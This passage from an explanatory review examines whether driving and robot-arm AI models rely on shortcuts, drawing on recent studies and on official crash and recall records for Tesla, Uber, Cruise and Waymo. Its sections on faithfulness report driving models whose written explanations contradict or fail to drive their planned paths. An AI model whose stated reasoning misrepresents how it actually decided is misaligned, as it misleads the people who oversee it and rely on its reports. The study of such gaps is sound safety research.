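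All these models are now well behind the leading ones, and none of them was steering a car. The results suggest that a model can often answer without applying any visual category, not that it has a strange category of turning cars. If so, a fluent description of a scene is poor evidence of what the model has recognised.

### Driving without pictures

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Impromptu-VLA, a path-planning model with 3 billion parameters. The model receives one front-camera image and a text description of the car's state and its last three seconds of movement. He, Lu and colleagues removed or altered the image without retraining the model. They tested it open-loop on nuScenes and closed-loop on NeuroNCAP, a simulator with hazards such as a stationary car in the vehicle's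 path. A higher NeuroNCAP score means safer driving.

| Image | nuScenes error (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| Visual features shuffled in blocks of eight | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

Removing the image raised the open-loop error by only 7% but lowered the closed-loop score by 15%. He and colleagues conclude that vision matters more when the model's actions affect the situations it faces next. In one example, the model braked for a stationary car when it had the image but drove on when it did not.

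The closed-loop figures, however, are hard to interpret. The model collided in more than three quarters of the scenarios even with an unaltered image, so its performance had little room to fall. It did worse with a blurred image than with no image, and one kind of scrambling improved its score, which He and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. They tested only one model.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with different inputs missing. For the training data, they took about 50,000 moments from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each. GPT-4.1 was given the true positions of nearby objects and the path the driver went on to take, so its explanations rationalised a known path. The table gives the models' scores out of 100 for three-second plans.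 In the closed-loop test, other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

| What the model used | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, driving data and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and driving data, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Driving data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, without the past path | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning, no driving data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

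"Driving data" here means a text description of the car's current state, past path and navigation goal. A model given only this data did as well as one given all the inputs, so the ego-status shortcut also appears when the car's status is given as text.

The blind model's score, like those of the camera-free planners, mainly shows a weakness in the test. But when the team gave the fully equipped model images of a contradictory scene, its scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.3, which shows that it made almost no use of the images in planning.

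### Does the path follow the explanation?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, but only faithful reasoning would reveal which categories the model uses when it drives.

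Song and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores again hardly moved (92.4 and 92.2). They then kept the images and the car's current state but mirrored the sideways part of its past path, so a car that had been merging left appeared to have been merging right. The planned path changed direction too. Every explanation the team checked contradicted the plan. The model would give correct reasons for a left turn and then plan a right turn.

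The mirrored path is the more revealing test because the altered history conflicts with the picture. The model's explanation matched the picture, but its planned path matched the altered history. The model could therefore recognise from the scene which way to go, at least well enough to write it down, but did not use this when planning its path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, looked for the same gap in four existing models. They edited each model's explanation, for example changing a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the road was clear, and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might move it a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

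effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

Changing the model's explanation moved its path much less than blanking the cameras did. The model therefore used its images but made little use of its own explanation of them, which is a different failure from the one in Song's models.

Alpamayo 1.5 gave a very different result in *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the explanations of that model and of ORION, another driving model, in the CARLA simulator. When the replacement text mentioned a pedestrian ahead on an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 14.9 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. When the text mentioned a car, the difference was 20.1 metres. On another route, the model kept getting stuck, and its explanations mentioned imaginary speed bumps and animals. It finished the route in every trial when the researchers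 replaced those explanations with an instruction to accelerate.

Agreement between a model's explanations and its actions is weak evidence that the meaning of the explanations affects the actions. ORION's explanations matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but their meaning had no consistent effect. Text that had accompanied braking shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres on average, while the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

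Alpamayo 1.5 was also one of the four models Manalu's team tested, so the difference between the two studies' results needs explaining. CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on text, and Nguyen and colleagues describe their effect sizes as upper bounds. Manalu's team used recorded driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations for one recorded scene, and its path stayed the same. The text may guide this model mainly when the images are of little help.

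Training can probably strengthen the link between a model's explanations and its actions. Alpamayo 1.5 had extra reinforcement learning to align the two, and the effects in CARLA were three to five times as large as in its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the reinforcement learning may not account for the whole increase.

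### Learning what to say

Some developers train models to consider counterfactuals, such as whether an accident would have happened if another car had not pulled out. This should direct a model's attention to causes. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small models on accident videos, with and without the counterfactual step. Each model had to describe the scene and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going.

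Counterfactual training mostly made the models more cautious. After training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL chose "stop" in 46% of the cases that called for it, up from 22%. It chose "keep going" in 45% of the cases where that was right, down from 59%. On ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%.

Oh and Lee then hid parts of the video just before the collision. People changed their decision mainly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. The counterfactually trained Qwen model changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52% when a patch of background was hidden. Most of the other models also changed their decisions about as often whichever part was hidden, with or without the training.

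Oh and Lee conclude that the models learned a linguistic shortcut. Their results show that the training failed to make the models respond selectively to causes, but a simpler explanation fits much of the rest. A model that changes its decision half the time when some of the background is removed is unstable, and that instability could hide a modest sensitivity to the real cause. The shift towards braking could come from a generally lower threshold for braking. Alarming words do not seem to explain the shift, because adding neutral text to ordinary videos made the model brake more often (79%) than adding text about hazards did (72%).

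The same caution can make a model look better than it is on standard tests. On a separate set of ordinary drives, Oh and Lee looked at moments when the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways. Models without counterfactual training planned such a movement in 19% of these moments, and models with it in 6%. A model that rarely plans sideways movements can still score well on nuScenes, as the camera-free planners do, because most of the driving in that dataset is straight.

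### The same problem in robot arms

Robot arms allow cleaner experiments because the instruction defines the task and researchers can vary it independently of the scene. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. In one simulated scene, three such models were told to put a spoon on a towel but reached for a can of Coke. The spoon task and the can task came from different parts of the training collection, and the scene's appearance apparently determined which task the models attempted.

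Xing and colleagues trace this to how the collection came about. Laboratories recorded their own parts separately, each with few camera positions and few tasks, and the parts hardly overlap. For two parts with no viewpoints or tasks in common, they calculate how much viewpoint and task reveal about each other, on a scale from 0 to 1:

shared information = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two parts, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. With four viewpoints and four tasks in each part, all equally common, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which part a recording came from, but knowing the part now determines less of what the robot should do. Breaking the link between viewpoint and task requires overlap between the parts.

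An experiment with a real robot arm supports this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a widely used pretrained robot model, on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint instead of the one requested. Adding a third task filmed from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. In simulation, another model's success fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, with each still tied to its own task.

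Training data alone do not determine whether a model learns a shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained different models on the same recordings, in which task A always came with cue A and task B with cue B. They then asked for task A in the presence of cue B, and the reverse. This test distinguishes a robot that takes the shortcut, by attempting the task that matches the cue, from one that attempts the requested task but fails.

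When the viewpoints differed greatly, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it but completed only 10% of the tasks. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language model with others made it more prone to shortcuts, even when the replacement scored better on general benchmarks.

To find where in the network the cue has its effect, Gerigk and colleagues compared the network's internal state in a crossed trial with its usual states for the requested task and for the task matching the cue. They then blocked the action part of the network from reading the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In early layers, the image shifted the state towards the cue's task. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers, but in the models that took shortcuts, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

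The remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features, and trains the visual part of the network to make those predictions fail. This makes the image an unreliable guide to the task during training and makes the instruction easier to use. The table gives percentages before and after task scrubbing.

| Model | Requested task completed, crossed trials | Shortcut taken, crossed trials | Task completed, familiar trials |
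|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

For π0.5, a successor to π0, the method failed in one of three training runs. On a real arm, it raised the success of a version of SmolVLA from 0% to 100% in crossed trials with a misleading cup colour and background. But the team set the scrubbing strength for each model partly by its success in crossed trials, and every experiment had only two tasks. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable success with another method, which trains the robot to predict how the task will unfold regardless of viewpoint. Success in the paper's swapped-viewpoint test rose from 0% to 58%.

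After scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, but that cue no longer controlled the action. Retraining a network's last layer on bird photographs had a similar effect.

### Right in words, wrong in action

A model may therefore have a roughly human category in its language but not use it when it acts. Song's mirrored-path test is the most direct evidence for this in driving, because the correct category and the incorrect action appear in the same output. However, the category is only something like "this situation calls for a left turn", and the test provides little evidence about richer concepts such as right of way. The robot experiments make the idea more plausible because they show that an instruction and a cue can compete to control one network's actions, but they do not test whether a robot could have described its task correctly while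 doing the wrong one.

Chembu and colleagues compared the answers and planned paths of 13 driving models that use language. Their questions distinguish things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and from irrelevant things, such as a parked van. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with error in the planned path (−0.1). They take this as evidence that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.5. Even a correlation of zero across models would not show that any one model plans its path without using the information in its answers.

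Their results also raise the possibility that learning to drive damages the concepts a model started with. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while Alpamayo 1.5, which they pair with it as a driving model built on the same base, answered 36.9%. Guessing would have scored 45.8%. A score below chance suggests that something besides lost understanding lowered the result. One possible cause is that any reply without a recognisable answer counted as wrong. OpenREAD, a driving model whose training rewarded correct answers separately from driving, scored only 2.3 points below its general counterpart.

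## Crashes and recalls in the official record

When a self-driving car fails on a public road, nobody has deliberately separated the cues its software might be using. The evidence comes from crash investigators and the company that runs the car, who want to know whether the car was safe and who was responsible. They only sometimes ask what the software had learned.

In the United States, most of this evidence goes through two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can press a company to recall a defective product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. A company that finds a safety defect files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, how the company discovered it and the remedy. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so their recalls are usually software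 updates, which they may finish before filing the report.

### The side of a trailer

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The NTSB found that the car was travelling at 74 mph and that neither its collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking had activated.

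Tesla said that its system failed to detect the trailer because the trailer blended into the bright sky, according to the trucking magazine Overdrive in *NTSB: Trucker partially to blame in fatal 2016 crash*. That would be a case of poor sensing. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. Tesla's explanation could still be right, because a trailer can be hard to distinguish from a bright sky even without glare.

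NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) instead points to the system's design. The camera's processor identified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the trailer was crossing its path. Automatic braking also required the camera and radar to agree, so the car might not have braked even if the camera had recognised the trailer.

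NHTSA tested a similar Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided a collision in most tests where they approached another vehicle from behind, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed their automatic braking for such collisions.

The tests show that this type of system could fail even without a bright sky, but they do not isolate the vehicle's shape as the cause, because a crossing vehicle also moves differently and is in view for less time. An earlier research project cited by NHTSA found that braking systems often recognised crossing targets very late or not at all.

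Whether the camera had the wrong category depends on what its designers wanted it to recognise. The category it had learned was far too narrow for detecting vehicles in general, but it worked as intended for detecting the rear ends of vehicles ahead. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect. The NTSB similarly found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", as quoted in ISHN's *Driver errors overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash*. Of the three diagnoses, too little data about vehicles seen from the side fits best, although the engineers chose this limitation.

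### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was not watching the road. The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, is unusually informative because investigators reconstructed what the software registered from moment to moment.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or continue along the neighbouring lane, although she was steadily crossing the road.

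The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to steer around her. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to the design, which made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Pedestrians often cross at crosswalks, but a crosswalk isn't what makes someone a pedestrian, so a system that expects people to cross only there fails in the same way as one that has learned a shortcut. However, the NTSB traced this assumption to the way Uber's engineers designed the system and did not show that a network had learned it from data.

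All three diagnoses explain part of this crash. The wrong category best explains why the system did not label her a pedestrian or predict that she would cross. The unstable labels suggest that the system also had trouble applying the categories it had, possibly because it had too little data about people pushing bicycles. During the final second, it had recognised the danger, but the programmed delay overrode that recognition. Poor detection explains little, because the sensors had registered an object in time for the car to stop or slow considerably.

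### Wrong predictions about other vehicles

In March 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had recently advised NHTSA, reports Cruise's explanation in the IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cruise said a model had estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus, then rejected data from the lidar, a laser scanner, that located it correctly.

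Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, described the error somewhat differently in April 2023. He said the software had recognised that the bus could bend, but lost sight of its front section and predicted the rear section's movement from where it expected the front to go. In Cummings's version, the system's category of buses was too narrow or it had too little experience of long ones, whereas in Vogt's it had a suitable category but made a bad prediction from it. In both versions, the software relied on a prediction when its sensors were providing better information, so poor sensing is an unlikely explanation.

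Cummings also describes a June 2022 crash in which a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn and an oncoming Toyota Prius hit it. The Cruise car's software had predicted that the Prius, which was in the right-hand lane, would turn, but the Prius was going too fast to make the turn. If the software based its prediction on the lane, this would be a shortcut, because cars in that lane may often turn but this one couldn't at that speed. Cummings does not say which cues the software used.

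Two collisions involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, look even more like the result of a shortcut. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards, with the pickup angled into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit it too. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The problem arose when the towed vehicle's rearmost wheels were turned sharply, so that it stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck.

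The direction a vehicle faces and the angle of its wheels normally help predict where it will go, but these cues can mislead when a tow truck is pulling the vehicle. A predictor that relied on them would therefore work in nearly all traffic but fail in this case. The same pickup misled two cars minutes apart, which suggests a systematic error rather than a momentary fault.

But Waymo did not say which features its software had used. It called the situation exceptionally rare, so the software may simply have had too little data about vehicles under tow. Engineers could test for a shortcut in a simulator by keeping the pickup's movement the same and changing only the direction it faced or the angle of its wheels. If the predicted path changed with either, that would be good evidence of a shortcut. The filing reports no such test and describes the fix only as a new software release.

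### School buses

The most fully documented case involves Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, where most of the documented violations happened, drivers must stop and stay stopped while a bus displays these signals.

#### The first violations

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and initially stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two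 million miles a week.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating while children were travelling to and from school, as the Austin district had requested, and whether it had fixed the software (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

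#### Waymo's explanation

Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December and explained the failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. When a car was yielding to a school bus, its software sometimes classified the car as possibly impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

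This feature had existed for some time without causing violations. They began with software that Waymo released in August 2025 and deployed widely in mid-September. The software changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result the system began to classify itself as blocking priority vehicles when it had stopped for a school bus.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, while investigating an increase in such events. The company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

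If Waymo's account is right, the best explanation is that the cars classified the situation correctly but their decision overrode that classification. They had stopped or were stopping for the buses, so they had usually recognised that they needed to stop. The remedy Waymo describes also addresses the order of priorities rather than how the cars recognise buses.

However, the software applied "impeding a priority vehicle" to cases where people would not. A school bus that has stopped to let children off is not waiting for other traffic to clear, so a car that has stopped for it is generally not impeding it. The category may have been wrong, or it may have been sound and the software may have predicted the bus's next move poorly. Waymo's description fits the second explanation somewhat better, since the trouble began when the prediction method changed. Either way, the software judged the bus's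 signals correctly but its movement incorrectly, and it acted on the incorrect judgement.

The Atlanta incident is harder to classify. A school bus's stop arms are on the driver's side, so the car may not have been able to detect them when it approached from the right. Poor sensing could therefore have contributed at first, but it wouldn't explain why the car continued past an extended stop arm after rounding the bus.

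#### The remote worker's answer

The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

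The car then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

This failure differed from the one Waymo had described in December. The question contained the right category, and stopping was the right action. The worker made the immediate error, and the system acted on the worker's answer despite what its own sensors may have indicated. It is unclear how confident the software was before it asked. It may have had trouble applying the category, since a person who could see the signals clearly would not have needed to ask. Or Waymo may have programmed it to ask for confirmation whenever it stopped for a school bus.

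Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, four before the Waymo car and one after. The NTSB describes them as passenger vehicles and does not mention any automation, so people were presumably driving them. We would not normally conclude from such a violation that a driver has a strange concept of a school bus, because the driver may have been inattentive, unsure of the law or simply ignoring it. The same caution applies to drawing that conclusion about a self-driving car.

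#### Did the fix work?

By late January, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson said incidents had continued after the recall and software update, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. The agency will also examine what caused these later incidents.

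Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also reports that the total number of incidents is withheld as confidential in NHTSA's document.

Without that number, the fact that most incidents came after the fix does not show that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, but almost a year had passed since the fix when NHTSA opened its query. If there had been ten incidents a month for the two months before the fix and two a month for the twelve months after it, 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. Austin's count did rise more slowly after the update, from 19 in late November to 23 in late January, but schools were closed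 for part of that time.

The later incidents show that the conflict with priority vehicles was not the only cause, or that the update did not fully remove it. The remote worker's mistake accounts for at least one of them. If NHTSA finds that the cars often failed to notice the signals, poor sensing or a wrong category would become a more likely explanation for the later incidents. That finding would not change the explanation for the autumn 2025 incidents unless Waymo's account of them was also wrong.

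### Flooded roads

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, whose software might slow them but not stop them for such water on higher-speed roads.

Here too, the software seems to have recognised the danger but given it too little weight, although "potentially untraversable" could describe a water depth that it considered very likely to be dangerous or one that it considered probably safe. The fault lay in sensing if the software wrongly estimated the water as shallow, and in the decision if it estimated the depth correctly but continued anyway. The defect was limited to faster roads, which slightly favours the second explanation. A sudden stop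 is riskier there, so the software may have required stronger evidence before stopping. Waymo does not say whether this was the reason.

While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. These interim measures did not change how the software handled floods. They can prevent further incidents, but they provide no evidence about what went wrong.

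### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in total drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the software wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first explanation means that the software categorised the zone correctly but let another priority override that category. The second could mean that it used the wrong category or that it lacked sensing or data. The wording doesn't specify which explanation applies to which event. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs, so failed recognition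 is the better explanation there. For the Bay Area, it gives both explanations.

Waymo addressed both possible faults in one update, which improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Because the changes came together, even complete success would not have shown which fault had been responsible. A more informative test would show the software the same arrangement of cones with and without another hazard nearby. If it entered the closed lane only when the hazard was present, it was probably giving the hazard priority.

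Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, but the problem returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, but had not yet developed a permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

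On the same day, Waymo filed a recall concerning police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The system had evidently treated the officer's signals as authoritative while it could see them. Poor sensing is the closest diagnosis, though a person would usually remember an officer who had just disappeared behind a truck. The software may have failed to retain what it had seen, or retained it but stopped acting on it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

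### Phantom braking

Cars sometimes brake hard for no apparent reason, a problem known as phantom braking. Cummings reports that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y by May 2022. It also occurs in cars from other manufacturers, and Cummings describes its cause as "still a mystery".

The software might brake for a shadow or an overhead sign because it relies on a feature they share with real obstacles, which would be an example of shortcut learning. A noisy sensor could also produce a brief false detection. Or the software could correctly estimate that an obstacle is unlikely but brake anyway, because its designers set a low threshold for emergency braking.

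A driver's complaint is unlikely to show whether a shadow caused the car to brake, since the driver sees only that the road looked clear. To show that it did, someone would have to add and remove the shadow while keeping the rest of the scene the same, and check whether the braking changed. A threshold set too low would also produce false alarms, for many unrelated reasons.

The threshold also connects phantom braking to the crashes in Florida and Tempe. NHTSA noted that the designers of Tesla's emergency braking and similar systems had tried to avoid braking for false alarms, and Uber had added its one-second delay for the same reason. For a detector of a given quality, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed obstacles. A system whose categories are correct but whose detections are uncertain can therefore produce both phantom braking and failures to brake.

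### What the records leave out

Companies write the most detailed public accounts of these failures, and they have legal and commercial reasons to choose their words carefully. The four Waymo filings discussed here, on the towed pickup, school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, all have a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in three, and in the fourth it is marked "not reported". Some of the defect descriptions partly explain the failure, as with the school buses, but none identifies the features the software relied on.

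NHTSA can ask for more. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall over flooded roads, it told Waymo to file an amended report because the first one did not describe a remedy. Its earlier questions about school buses, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), were much more searching. It asked for:

- how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses
- when the software or a remote worker may decide to proceed past one
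- video of each incident, with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go
- an explanation of the decision that led to each possible violation, with further data on perception and planning if the video was not enough

Complete answers could show whether a car had recognised the bus's signals when it started to move. That would largely distinguish cases where the software overrode a correct category from cases of poor sensing. The answers would be less useful for telling whether the software relied on a spurious cue or a core cue. A log might record that the software assigned a probability of 90% to "stopped school bus", but not whether it did so because of the flashing lights, the bus's colour or the children nearby.

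The incidents that attract attention are also an unrepresentative sample. The Atlanta investigation began with a media report, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Errors in less closely watched situations may continue for much longer before anyone notices. Injuries also attract investigators, whatever caused them. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, but that is not evidence that the car failed to recognise her.

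Shortcuts also produce many correct decisions, which leave no official record. If a car stopped for school buses only when the surrounding traffic stopped, its successes would look the same as those of a car that recognised the buses' signals. Investigators would learn of the difference only when the other traffic failed to stop and someone reported the car. Even then, they would need to compare the failure with successful stops to identify the cue the car was using.

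The laboratory experiments described earlier avoid this problem by testing planners on both kinds of case. They show that training can produce planners that rely on misleading cues, but most of those planners were research models. Waymo's filings do not show how much of its software is a trained network and how much is rules written by engineers. A fault in either can make a car drive past a bus, but only a fault in what a network learned is evidence about shortcut learning.

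### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Reports of failures also don't show how often the cars drive safely. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that the company calculated itself and that Rivers repeats. If it is right, Waymo's cars have about one serious crash for every twenty that comparable human drivers have over the same distance.

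Cummings wrote that, for the same amount of driving, self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars driven by people. The article doesn't include her calculation. The two figures can both be correct, because they cover different kinds of crash, and Cummings was writing several years earlier about more than one company's cars. A car that brakes unexpectedly may often be hit from behind without anyone being seriously hurt.

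Any comparison with human drivers also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo keeps its cars off some roads in bad weather and, since November 2026, off freeways. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same conditions. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable.

A low average crash rate is good evidence that the cars handle ordinary traffic well, but it is little evidence about whether they use human categories in rare situations. Suppose a car had 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary roads, but on one mile in every 100,000 it badly misclassified a situation, and its risk on that mile was 1,000 times the average human driver's. These rare miles would add 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the human crash rate to its total. The car would still have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall.

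Many of the failures described here did not affect the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus violations covered by its December 2025 filing or from the closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026. To find out how well its cars handle school buses, we would need to know how often they illegally pass a stopped bus when they encounter one.

At about two million miles a week, the 12 citations from autumn 2025 amount to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles contained no stopped school bus, and not every violation leads to a citation, so NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the company's filing includes neither that rate nor the rate for Waymo's cars.

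## Direct comparisons of machine and human categories

Removing a car from a photograph or blanking a camera can show that one cue affects a model's answers, but not how far the model's whole category differs from the human one, because the model may rely on that cue in only a few cases and match human answers in the rest. To measure the overall difference, researchers give people and models the same large set of images and compare which ones each gets wrong or treats as alike.

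### Error consistency

Two classifiers that each get 80% of images right may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two classifiers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The statistic κ compares the observed agreement with this value. It is 1 if the classifiers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

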